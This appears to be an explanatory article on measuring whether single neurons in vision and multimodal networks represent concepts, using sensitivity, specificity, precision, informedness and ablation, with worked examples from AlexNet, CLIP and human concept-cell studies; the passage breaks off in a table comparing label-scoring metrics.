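# Sensitivity, specificity and causal effect as tests of whether a single neuron represents a concept in a multimodal model

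## What it would mean for one neuron to stand for a concept

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through many layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is a single number, called the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are right, but it does not assign meanings to the neurons in between. Researchers therefore have to examine each network to find out whether any of its neurons corresponds to something a person would recognise.

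Researchers keep finding inner neurons that seem to stand for a concept. Some have high activations for dog faces or for lamps. In models that handle both pictures and language, some respond to one particular person or character, whether shown as a photograph, a drawing or a printed name. If such a neuron really stood for the character, researchers could monitor it to learn what the model had recognised, and change it to change what the model does. But "stand for" can mean several things, and a neuron may stand for a concept in one sense but not in another.

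### Neurons in three kinds of model

Much of the early work used convolutional image classifiers. AlexNet, a much-studied example from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe its structure in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. The first layer has 96 filters. Each filter covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels and moves across the image four pixels at a time, computing the same weighted sum at every position, which produces a grid of values. A filter and its grid together form a channel, which counts as one neuron. To get one activation per picture, researchers have to reduce the grid to a single number, for instance by taking its largest value. The network has five convolutional layers, the last with 256 channels, followed by two layers of 4,096 neurons without grids and an output layer of 1,000 neurons, one per category.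 The output neuron for "tiger shark" stands for tiger sharks because the designers set it up to, so the open question is whether neurons in the hidden layers also stand for concepts.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder does the same for a caption. Training moves the vectors of a picture and its own caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The training set had 400 million pairs, according to *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues, 2022). The image encoder is either a ResNet or a transformer. In the ResNet, a deeper relative of AlexNet, a neuron is again a channel. The transformer cuts the picture into square patches and keeps a vector for each. Its layers alternate between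 attention, which moves information between patches, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each patch separately. A neuron in the transformer is one hidden value of an MLP, and it has a separate activation at every patch.

A language model that takes images usually has an image encoder of this sort at the front. A projection layer, a small learned mapping, converts the encoder's vectors into the kind the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes the picture and words as one sequence. *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the general scheme, in which every input becomes tokens (the pieces that make up the sequence), the tokens become vectors, and researchers can study the result at several levels, including single neurons. The neurons in question are hidden values in the language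 model's own MLP layers, and each has one activation at every position in the sequence, whether that position holds image or text.

### Words in pixels, captions and tokens

Text can reach these models by three routes, and the term "multimodal" doesn't distinguish between them. A word in the picture, such as a shop sign or a name printed on a white background, arrives as pixels, and the image encoder has to recognize the letters. A caption for CLIP's text encoder arrives as characters and passes through a separate network with its own neurons. In a language model, words arrive as tokens in the same sequence as the picture.

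The multimodal neurons that Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* are on the image side of CLIP. They never receive captions, and the text they respond to is words visible in the image. Goh and colleagues considered agreement between CLIP's image and text sides less interesting, because CLIP is trained to produce it. It is more surprising that a single neuron's activation rises for both a photograph of a spider and a picture of the word "spider".

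The usual claim about a language model that takes images is that the same neuron fires both at positions holding pieces of a picture and at positions holding word tokens. This differs from the claim about CLIP, so evidence for the CLIP claim does not support it.

Anyone testing a neuron for the concept "spider" also has to decide whether a picture that shows only the word "spider" contains that concept. The neuron's score will depend on the decision.

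### Concept cells in the human brain

In the 1960s, the neuroscientists Jerry Lettvin and Jerzy Konorski came up almost simultaneously with the idea that one cell might stand for one thing, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. The term "grandmother cell" comes from Lettvin's version, a cell that responds to the sight of one's grandmother.

For decades, researchers had little means of testing this. Then Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight epilepsy patients. To locate the source of the patients' seizures, surgeons had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In a screening session, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals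 and objects, and noted which ones set off a response in any unit. (A unit is a single cell, or a few neighbouring cells whose signals the electrode cannot separate.) In a later session, they showed three to eight different views of each person, landmark, animal or object that had set off a response.

Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average each of these responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. One unit fired for all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own and for none of the other 80 pictures. A unit in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, the letters of her name, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for other Catwomen. In all, 51 units responded consistently to different views of the same person, building, animal or object. The researchers also tested responses to names in 18 of the 21 sessions and found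 only eight units that responded to both an individual and that individual's name, but to no other names.

A unit's score depends heavily on what counts as the concept. Some of the other 80 pictures showed Aniston together with Brad Pitt, and the unit did not fire for them. Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted these among the pictures that should not make it fire, so its score was perfect. Had they counted them as pictures of Aniston, the score would have been lower. Another unit fired for both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The researchers treated the two buildings as one landmark because the patient had taken both for the Sydney Opera House.

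Later work has found many more such cells. For *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. Of these, 339 responded to at least one picture, and 314 of those responded to exactly one. Among the 314, 86 also responded to the written name of what the picture showed, and the researchers call only these 86 "concept cells".

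Quian Quiroga and colleagues said in 2005 that they did not mean to imply that these were grandmother cells, and gave three reasons. First, some units responded to more than one individual. Second, a half-hour session can cover only a tiny part of everything a cell might respond to. Third, the researchers had found effective pictures at all. A person knows thousands of people and things, so if each cell responded to just one of them, ninety-odd pictures would rarely include it.

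*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that fewer than a million of the region's roughly one billion neurons help represent a given concept, and that each neuron helps represent between 50 and 150 concepts. Both figures are upper bounds, partly because the pictures shown to patients were of things that mattered to them, and partly because a set of 100 pictures cannot reveal a cell that responds to fewer than 1% of them. When a cell responds to two things, they are often related, as with Aniston and her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa, or Luke Skywalker and Yoda.

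Others draw the opposite conclusion from similar recordings. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that single-cell studies do not support distributed codes, in which a concept exists only as a pattern over many cells, and Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) replied to him in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* argues that the brain uses grandmother cells widely. Its evidence includes a neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and to a lesser degree for Whoopi Goldberg. Much of the dispute depends on how strictly a grandmother cell is defined. The response to Goldberg counts against this neuron if a grandmother cell must respond to one thing only, but it hardly matters if an observer only has to be able to tell from the cell who is on the screen.

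Goh and colleagues faced the same choice in describing CLIP's neurons. They found a Barack Obama neuron that also fires, more weakly, for Michelle Obama, and they took such associations as a reason not to call these units grandmother cells. They were wary even of the term "concept neuron", which they thought might encourage people to read too much into the units.

### Three claims and three tests

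Discussions of grandmother cells and concept neurons tend to conflate three claims. The first is that a neuron's activation, by itself, helps predict whether a concept is present. The second is that the neuron responds only to that concept. The third is that the model uses the neuron for that concept, so that how the model handles the concept depends on the neuron.

Four hypothetical neurons in a dog classifier show how a neuron can pass some of the tests of sensitivity, specificity and causal effect but fail others. Suppose one picture in ten contains a dog, and a neuron "fires" when its activation passes a set threshold.

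| Neuron | Fires on dog pictures | Fires on other pictures | "Dog" score if the neuron is set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal neuron | 95% | 40% | unchanged |
| Rare-pose neuron | 1% | 0% | unchanged |
| Constant neuron | 100% | 100% | falls |
| Disconnected dog neuron | 100% | 0% | unchanged |

The animal neuron carries information about dogs, since the chance of a dog rises from 10% to 21% when it fires and drops to about 1% when it is silent. But it also fires for many other things, and the model doesn't use it. The rare-pose neuron fires only for dogs, so it must carry some information about them, but the amount is close to zero. It is silent on almost every picture, and its silence only lowers the chance of a dog from 10% to 9.9%. The constant neuron has the same activation on every picture, so it carries no information about dogs, yet setting it to zero lowers the "dog"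 score. The disconnected neuron detects dogs perfectly but has no influence on the output.

In human recordings, concept cells respond to pictures, but people may not need these cells to recognise what they see. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides do not, in general, have trouble perceiving images. Rey and colleagues think the cells serve memory instead. So a claim about how a neuron is used has to name the behaviour that the neuron is supposed to affect.

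A model can also recognise a concept well without having a neuron for it. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even in which neighbourhood, but its researchers looked for a "San Francisco" neuron and found none. Goh and colleagues also reported that CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons, rather than with a separate neuron for each person.

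Three tests correspond roughly to the three claims:

- Sensitivity is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the neuron fires.
- Specificity is the share of inputs without the concept on which the neuron stays silent.
- Causal effect is the change in the model's output when a researcher sets the neuron's activation to another value and leaves the input alone.

Judging how much information a neuron carries requires both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity concerns whether the neuron responds to the concept alone, while causal effect concerns whether the rest of the network uses that information. The 2005 recordings tested sensitivity and specificity with about 90 pictures per session, but did not change any cell's activity. In an artificial network, a researcher can run a million pictures through the model, record every neuron, and overwrite any activation.

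### Top-activating examples

Most claims of concept neurons in artificial networks started from a simpler method than these tests. A researcher runs a large set of images through the network, sorts them by one neuron's activation and looks at the top-activating examples, which OpenAI calls dataset examples. The method needs no labels and no prior guess about what the neuron does, and the pattern is easy to see when the top images show spiders, Spider-Man costumes and the word "spider". Goh and colleagues credit Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh with discovering CLIP's Spider-Man neuron in the dataset examples.

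Some researchers turned the method into a score. Gale and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Bolei Zhou and others, who took the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit and had people judge what the crucial parts showed. If those parts showed lamps in 50 of the 60 images, the unit scored 50/60, or 0.83, as a lamp detector. Any unit that scored above 0.75 counted as an "object detector". Goh and colleagues looked beyond the top few images to hundreds of stimuli before choosing a neuron's label, and checked which English words, rendered as pictures, activated it most.

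A list of top-activating examples serves the same purpose as the screening session in the 2005 experiment. It suggests a concept, which the researcher then has to test on new pictures, including pictures of other things, because the list alone leaves room for error. ImageNet, the collection on which AlexNet trained, has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, or about 1,300 per category. If a neuron's top 60 images all came from one category, it might still not respond to the remaining 1,240 in that category, which would put its sensitivity below 5%. It might also fire almost as strongly for thousands of pictures from other categories, none of which would appear in the top 60.

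## Calculating sensitivity, specificity and precision from a neuron's activations

To test a neuron on more than its top-activating examples, a researcher needs a collection of images that people have labelled for the concept, and a firing threshold. Every image then falls into one of four cells:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron fires | hit | false alarm |
| Neuron is silent | miss | correct silence |

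All the usual measures come from these four counts:

- Sensitivity = hits / (hits + misses)
- Specificity = correct silences / (correct silences + false alarms)
- False-alarm rate = false alarms / (correct silences + false alarms), which is 1 − specificity
- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)
- Informedness = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Informedness equals sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a neuron that fires equally often with and without the concept. Of the hypothetical dog neurons above, the animal neuron, which fires on 95% of dog pictures and 40% of others, has an informedness of 0.55. The rare-pose neuron has 0.01 and the constant neuron has 0.

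Sensitivity, specificity and precision depend on the threshold and the test images as well as the neuron. Lowering the threshold can only add to the images counted as activating the neuron, so sensitivity and the false-alarm rate can rise but not fall, while precision can move either way. Researchers have used several thresholds: zero, a fixed share of the neuron's maximum activation, its 60th-highest activation across the images, and the value that maximises informedness. As an example of how the images affect the results, a bus neuron that also fires for lorries will have a lower false-alarm rate on pictures of kitchens than on pictures of motorways.

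### One neuron at two thresholds

Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 show the concept. The same neuron, on the same images, gives these results at a low and a high threshold:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hits (out of 1,000) | 900 | 300 |
| False alarms (out of 999,000) | 9,990 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.99997 |
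| Informedness | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 91% |

At the low threshold, the neuron fires on nearly every instance of the concept, but eleven out of twelve images that make it fire show something else. At the high threshold, almost all the images that make it fire show the concept, but it doesn't fire on 70% of the instances.

The top 60 images all lie above the high threshold. If the 30 false alarms are spread evenly among the 330 images above that threshold, about 55 of the 60 will show the concept. Someone who looks only at these 60 will not see the 700 instances of the concept below the high threshold, or the 10,560 images between the two thresholds, only 6% of which show the concept.

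*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduced an automatic method for labelling vision neurons and compared the labels with images at different activation levels in two ResNets. The labels tended to fit the 0.1% of images that activated a neuron most quite well, but the top 1% and top 5% showed things only slightly related to the label. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because if one image in a thousand shows the concept, nine-tenths of the top 1% will be other images even for a perfect detector.

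The specificity of 0.99 in the example means little when the base rate is so low, because the neuron still fires on 1% of the 999,000 images without the concept, which is about ten times the number of images that show it. A neuron that never fires has a specificity of 1. If not firing counts as classifying the concept as absent, that neuron also has an overall accuracy of about 99.9%, higher than the example neuron's 99.0% at its low threshold, even though it never detects the concept.

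Precision changes with the base rate even if the neuron's behavior stays the same. With sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, precision is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). At the low threshold, where *s* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.01, precision is 8.3% when one image in a thousand shows the concept, 91% when one in ten does, and 99% when half of them do. A researcher who tests a neuron on equal numbers of spider and non-spider pictures will therefore get a higher precision than on ordinary photographs, where spiders are rarer.

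### An index that compares averages

One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to compare average activations. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience for this purpose and used it in ablation experiments. Gale and colleagues call it class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS:

CCMAS = (mean on the class − mean off the class) / (mean on the class + mean off the class)

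Morcos and colleagues compute the index for the class with the highest mean activation. If activations cannot be negative, the index ranges from 0, when the neuron's mean activation is the same for every class, to 1, when only one class activates it. Neurons in some transformers can have negative activations, so these limits don't apply to them.

CCMAS can be high even when the two sets of activations overlap almost completely. Suppose a neuron's activation is always either 10 or 0. It is 10 on 100 of the 1,000 images that show the concept and on 9,990 of the 999,000 that don't. The means are 1 and 0.1, so CCMAS is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. But 90% of the concept images and 99% of the others have an activation of zero. Any threshold between 0 and 10 gives a sensitivity of 0.10, an informedness of 0.09 and a precision of 1%. CCMAS depends only on the ratio of the two means, and when most activations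 are zero, a few active images can make that ratio large.

Gale and colleagues also constructed the opposite case, a unit that is highly active for every class but slightly more active for one. All its top images come from that class, yet its CCMAS is only 0.06. In AlexNet, they found a unit with a CCMAS of 0.94, the highest in the hidden layers, but no class supplied more than 11 of its top 100 images. Another unit had a CCMAS of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, while the most common class among its top images was orangutans. A measure of selectivity for one class should not be nearly as high for a second class, but in that layer the average CCMAS was 0.85 for the highest-scoring class and 0.83 for the second-highest.

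Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class would score low on the index, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class in general. They also acknowledged that they tested only whole classes, not features such as fur or wheels.

### The "object detectors" of 2014 and their re-test

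The 60-image score described earlier comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They compared two networks with AlexNet's structure, one trained to classify ImageNet's objects and the other trained to classify 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets, using 2.4 million photographs. Crowd workers named the common theme of each unit's 60 images and marked any that did not fit it. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above the 75% cut-off. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units seemed to detect objects, which surprised the researchers because the network's training photographs had no object labels.

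This score uses only the extreme end of the top row of the two-by-two table. The workers also scored each label on the same 60 images they had used to choose it, which biases the score upward. Zhou and colleagues also tested object units on 8,220 scene photographs in which people had outlined every object, and plotted precision against sensitivity as the threshold varied. They judged the performance of many units to be very high. But later critics took the 75% rule, rather than those curves, as the definition of an object detector.

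Gale and colleagues ran ImageNet's photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded 233 units in the last convolutional layer and 4,977 in the two layers after it. For each unit, they found the class and threshold that gave the highest informedness. No unit was more active for every image of one class than for any image outside it. Which units counted as selective also depended on the measure. Across units, maximum informedness had a correlation of 0.15 with precision and 0.14 with CCMAS.

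Their main example is a unit that responds to Monarch butterflies. Of its top 60 images, 59 show Monarchs, so it easily passes the 2014 criterion. But AlexNet correctly classified 1,241 Monarch images, so those 59 give a sensitivity of 5%. The unit's activation was zero for 72 of the Monarch images that AlexNet classified correctly. At its best threshold, the unit has an informedness of 0.82. A stricter measure is the percentage of images in a class that activate a unit more than any image outside the class does. The highest score for any hidden unit on this measure was 8%, also for Monarchs.

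Gale and colleagues also report a false-alarm rate above 99% for the Monarch unit, but this figure is the share of non-Monarchs among the images that make the unit fire, or one minus precision. Their methods define the false-alarm rate in the usual way, and by that definition it cannot exceed 0.18, because the unit's informedness is 0.82.

The unit with the highest informedness, also for Monarchs, scored 0.91, so it must fire on at least 91% of Monarchs and at most 9% of other images. But Monarchs are only 0.17% of the images, and firing on 9% of the other 720,295 would produce about 65,000 false alarms, compared with at most 1,241 hits. (By these counts, false alarms can make up only about 98% of the unit's firings, so the reported "over 99%" seems slightly too high.) If half the test images were Monarchs, the same unit at the same threshold would have a precision above 90%. Gale and colleagues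 are right that nobody could tell from this unit's firing that a picture in a collection like ImageNet shows a Monarch. But the unit does carry a good deal of information about Monarchs, and its precision is low mostly because they are rare.

Gale and colleagues then re-tested units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16, which came after AlexNet. An earlier study had labelled some of the networks' units "bus" detectors using Network Dissection, which scores the overlap between the region where a unit fires and the region that shows the object. For the re-test, Gale and colleagues took 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Three of the categories are kinds of bus, so 300 of the 100,000 images were of buses. The table gives six of the 49 units they list. Its informedness column is the difference between the two columns before it.

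| Network and unit | Above zero on buses | Above zero on other images | Informedness at zero | Buses in top 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet (objects), 494 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 0.17 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet (objects), 582 | 100% | 83.4% | 0.17 | 58 |
| GoogLeNet (scenes), 824 | 100% | 91.4% | 0.09 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet (scenes), 663 | 96.0% | 38.0% | 0.58 | 15 |
| VGG-16 (scenes), 20 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 0.50 | 53 |
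| VGG-16 (scenes), 131 | 93.7% | 22.3% | 0.71 | 8 |

Unit 494 had the highest Network Dissection score for buses in the GoogLeNet trained on objects, but none of its top 100 images was a bus. Seven other units listed for that network also had none. No unit in any of the three networks reached 60 out of 100. Zero is the most lenient threshold, so a higher one might improve the informedness of many of these units.

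The measures can disagree badly, as they do for the two VGG-16 units. Of the seven VGG-16 units, unit 131 had the fewest buses in its top 100 images, but it separated buses from other images best at a threshold of zero, so a researcher who picked units by their top images would have missed it.

### Newer tests of hit rates and false alarms

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, tested the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of InceptionV3, a convolutional network that they had trained further to recognise ten kinds of scene. A program proposed a label for each neuron. The researchers then searched Google Images for the label and counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the test images from the search activated the neuron. The labels of 32 neurons passed. This method tests sensitivity on new images,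 which is an improvement on listing the images that activate a neuron most strongly.

The 2026 paper sets no limit on false alarms, but it reports their rate. It follows the procedure of *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), which defines this rate as the share of images retrieved with *other* labels that activate the neuron. One sentence in the 2026 paper defines it differently, but the median activations the paper lists fit the 2024 definition. For the 32 confirmed neurons, the false alarm rate ranges from 23% to 78%. Subtracting it from the hit rate gives informedness values from 0.15 for "pole, handrail" to 0.72 for "dishwasher", with a median of 0.39. A neuron labelled "crosswalk" scores 0.58, close to the 0.60 of a crosswalk neuron in the 2024 study, which used a different network and different training images.

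Sen Sarma and colleagues also tested whether each neuron's activations were higher for its own label than for other labels, and found a statistically significant difference for 29 of the 32 neurons. Showing this difference is much weaker than showing that a neuron detects its concept. The "fence" neuron easily passed the significance test, although it fires on 78% of other pictures as well as 99% of fence pictures.

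*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) shows how much a neuron's false-alarm rate depends on the threshold and the dataset. The study measured false-alarm rates for neurons in ResNet50V2, another convolutional network, at four thresholds on pictures from Google Images and on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. On the Google pictures, a neuron labelled "central reservation" fired on 85% of non-target images at a threshold of zero, 20% at two-fifths of its maximum, and 3% at three-fifths. On ADE20K, its rate at a threshold of zero was 45%. Other neurons had higher false-alarm rates on ADE20K than on the Google pictures. At two-fifths of the maximum, the rate for "crosswalk" was 1.5% on the Google pictures and 9.8% on ADE20K.

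Dalal and colleagues wanted to attach these rates to a neuron's label as error margins, so that a user would know how far to trust it. In their example, a "buffet" neuron fires on 12.4% of images without a buffet when the threshold is a fifth of its maximum activation. They conclude that when the neuron fires, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This doesn't follow, because 12.4% is a share of the images without a buffet, not of the images that make the neuron fire. The neuron fires on 83.6% of buffet images at a threshold of zero, so it fires on at most that share at the higher threshold. If one image in a hundred shows a buffet, at least about 94% of the neuron's detections at the higher threshold will be wrong.

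Researchers still use top-activating images as evidence about neurons in CLIP-type models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) judged neurons in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, by giving GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asking whether they showed a single coherent feature. They present the result as a rough measure of trends across whole populations of neurons, which is reasonable, but it cannot give the sensitivity or specificity of any one neuron.

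The same paper contains a far better test of two neurons in Pythia, a text-only language model. Both had responded to JavaScript code in a large text collection. One was a "Rosetta neuron", meaning that a separately trained model had a neuron with a closely matching activation pattern, and the other was not. Dravid and colleagues ran a new, labelled collection of code in several programming languages through the model and ranked the pieces by each neuron's activation. From the top of each ranking, they selected as many pieces as there were JavaScript pieces in the collection. They scored the selections by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is high only if both are. The Rosetta neuron scored 0.98 and the other neuron 0.09, compared with 0.06 for a random selection. The other neuron seems to respond to web programming more broadly.

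This is one hand-picked neuron, and JavaScript was probably about 6% of the code, which is far more common than Monarchs are in ImageNet. But it shows that a single hidden neuron can have both high sensitivity and high precision on new data, so the poor scores in AlexNet don't generalize to all neurons.

### Partial detectors and mismatched concepts

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest a moderate standard, under which a unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. The neuron in the worked example fails at the low threshold because of its false alarms and at the high threshold because of its misses.

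A neuron can fail that standard and still be useful to the network. Later layers receive its exact activation, along with those of many other neurons, so they don't have to treat it as a yes-or-no answer. At the low threshold, firing raises the chance that the concept is present from 0.1% to 8.3%. If a second neuron were equally good and made its errors independently, both firing together would raise the chance to 89%. Real neurons tend to share their errors. In Dalal and colleagues' results, three "skyscraper" neurons fire on 55%, 70% and 52% of non-skyscraper pictures. All three would fire together on 20% of those pictures if their errors were independent, but they actually do so on 29%. The combination is still much better than any of the three alone. Dalal and colleagues regard high false-alarm rates as unsurprising if the network spreads its information over groups of neurons.

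Different parts of a neuron's activation range may also carry different information. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that in some layers, low activations go with general concepts such as "building" or "sky", and higher ones with more specific objects. A single threshold would count the low activations as errors. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), masking only the highest activations changed a network's predictions about as much as masking lower ones, which is some evidence that networks use the lower activations too.

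The other reply is that object classes are the wrong concepts to test. Zhou and colleagues found six lamp units in their scene network, each for a particular type of lamp. A perfect detector for one type would have low sensitivity for "lamp", since it would miss the other types. A unit's concept can also be broader than any one class. Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activate one AlexNet unit, and every volunteer saw dogs in them. The photograph that activated the unit most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor". ImageNet has no single category for dogs, so a unit that fired for dogs of every breed would have low precision for any one ImageNet class. Gale and colleagues think that the Monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

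This reply is plausible, and it weakens the conclusion that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no detectors of any kind. It doesn't justify the original labels, though, because if the unit detects an orange-and-black pattern, "Monarch detector" is the wrong name for it. It is always possible to narrow or widen a concept until it fits the images a neuron fired on, so the revised label has to be tested with the same four counts as the old one, on images that weren't used to choose it.

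## Scoring a neuron's label and detecting a wrong one

For most neurons, researchers don't know in advance which concept to test, so they need a way to propose a label and a way to tell whether it is wrong. A label can be too broad, like "animal" for a neuron that fires only for dogs, or too narrow, like "black cat" for a neuron that fires for all cats. Many commonly used scores detect only one of these errors.

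### Comparing activation maps with labelled pixels

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced an influential automatic method for convolutional networks. It relies on Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that show particular colours, textures, objects and scenes. The method has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and keep the neuron's whole grid of activations, called its activation map.
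2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the neuron is above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are either marked or labelled with it. This ratio, taken over the whole dataset, is the intersection over union, or IoU.
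5. Find the concept with the highest IoU and call the neuron a detector for it if the IoU is above 0.04, the cut-off that *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives.

If the four counts are of pixels rather than images, IoU is hits / (hits + misses + false alarms), so 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/sensitivity − 1. A neuron can therefore reach an IoU of 0.04 with a precision and a sensitivity of only 7.7% each, or with perfect precision and a sensitivity of 4%. Some leniency makes sense because activation maps are much coarser than hand-drawn outlines. But the cut-off is harder to reach for common concepts. A neuron that fires on 0.5% of pixels can't exceed 0.04 for a concept that covers an eighth of all pixels, even if it never fires outside the concept.

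*Network Dissection* and its follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), acknowledge that a neuron also scores badly if its concept is missing from Broden. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that the neuron lacks a clear concept.

### Labels from CLIP scores and captions

CLIP-Dissect labels a neuron without hand-marked pixels. It records the neuron's activation on every image in a probing dataset, the set of images used to test neurons. CLIP then scores how well each image matches each word on a list, and CLIP-Dissect gives the neuron the word whose scores best match its activations. The list can simply be the 20,000 most common English words. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, object that a fixed list limits the labels to what the user expects.

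Captioning methods instead write a free-form description of the examples that activate a neuron most. MILAN (2022) does this with a small network trained on human annotations. Hoang and colleagues used GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. For each neuron, they collected the 50 images with the highest activations and kept the 36 whose CLIP vectors lay closest together. They tiled these into one picture and asked GPT-4V what the images had in common.

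They tried this on 100 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron's correct label is known, and counted 99 of the labels as interpretable. Some were too broad. The neurons for great white shark, tiger shark and hammerhead all got the label "sharks", and the neuron for Komodo dragon got "reptiles". The neuron for tench, a freshwater fish, got "people holding fish", which may reflect how people photograph tench more than the fish itself.

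### Two vectors and 18 scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that almost every published way of scoring a label compares two lists of numbers. The activation vector *a* holds the neuron's activation on each image in the probing dataset. The concept vector *c* holds the probability that the label applies to each image. Those probabilities can come from existing annotations, crowd workers, another model or, for generated images, the prompts used to make them. Some scores need binary values, so they set a chosen top fraction of the activations to 1 and the rest to 0, and round the probabilities to 0 or 1. The label's score is a function *s*(*a*, *c*).

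Oikarinen and colleagues fitted evaluations from 19 studies into this framework and compared 18 scores. The framework covers labels that describe what makes a neuron fire, not how the neuron affects the output.

Their terminology can mislead readers who think of the neuron as a detector, because it treats the neuron's firing as the truth and the label as a prediction of it, which reverses the meaning of the results. Their "recall" is the share of firings to which the label applies, which is precision as defined earlier, and their "precision" is sensitivity. The choice is defensible, since a good label should let someone predict when the neuron fires.

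Their introductory example has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires for the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". The table translates their scores and adds specificity, which can be calculated from the same pictures.

| Label | Precision (their "recall") | Sensitivity (their "precision") | Specificity | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
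| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | undefined | 0.5 |

Precision can't distinguish the label "pet" from "animal", and sensitivity can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat". Raters who see only a neuron's top-activating examples, as in the 2014 study of object detectors, measure only precision, so they will accept a label that is far too broad. IoU falls for every wrong label. Specificity also falls for "dog" and "cat", but the drop is large only because half the pictures show pets.

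### Removing half the labels, or doubling them

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores detect both errors by taking a suitable label for each neuron and damaging the label's concept vector in two ways.

- The missing-labels test imitates a label that is too narrow. Each entry *c*ᵢ keeps its value with probability 0.5 and otherwise becomes 0.
- The extra-labels test imitates a label that is too broad. Every 1 stays, and each 0 becomes 1 with probability *m* / (*n* − *m*), where *n* is the number of images and *m* the number to which the label applies. On average this doubles the number of labelled images.

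Writing *c*′ for the damaged vector, the result for one neuron is the average change in score:

Δ*s* = E[*s*(*a*, *c*′) − *s*(*a*, *c*)]

Every score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a change counts as a drop if Δ*s* is below −0.001. A score passes if it drops for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues required this both for real neurons and for simulated ideal neurons that fire exactly when the label applies. The real neurons came from eight settings, including hidden and output neurons of image classifiers and output neurons of GPT-2, a text-only language model.

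The table shows how often the main scores dropped for real neurons.

| Score | Their name, if different | Drops when half the labels go | Drops when the labels double | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC | | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
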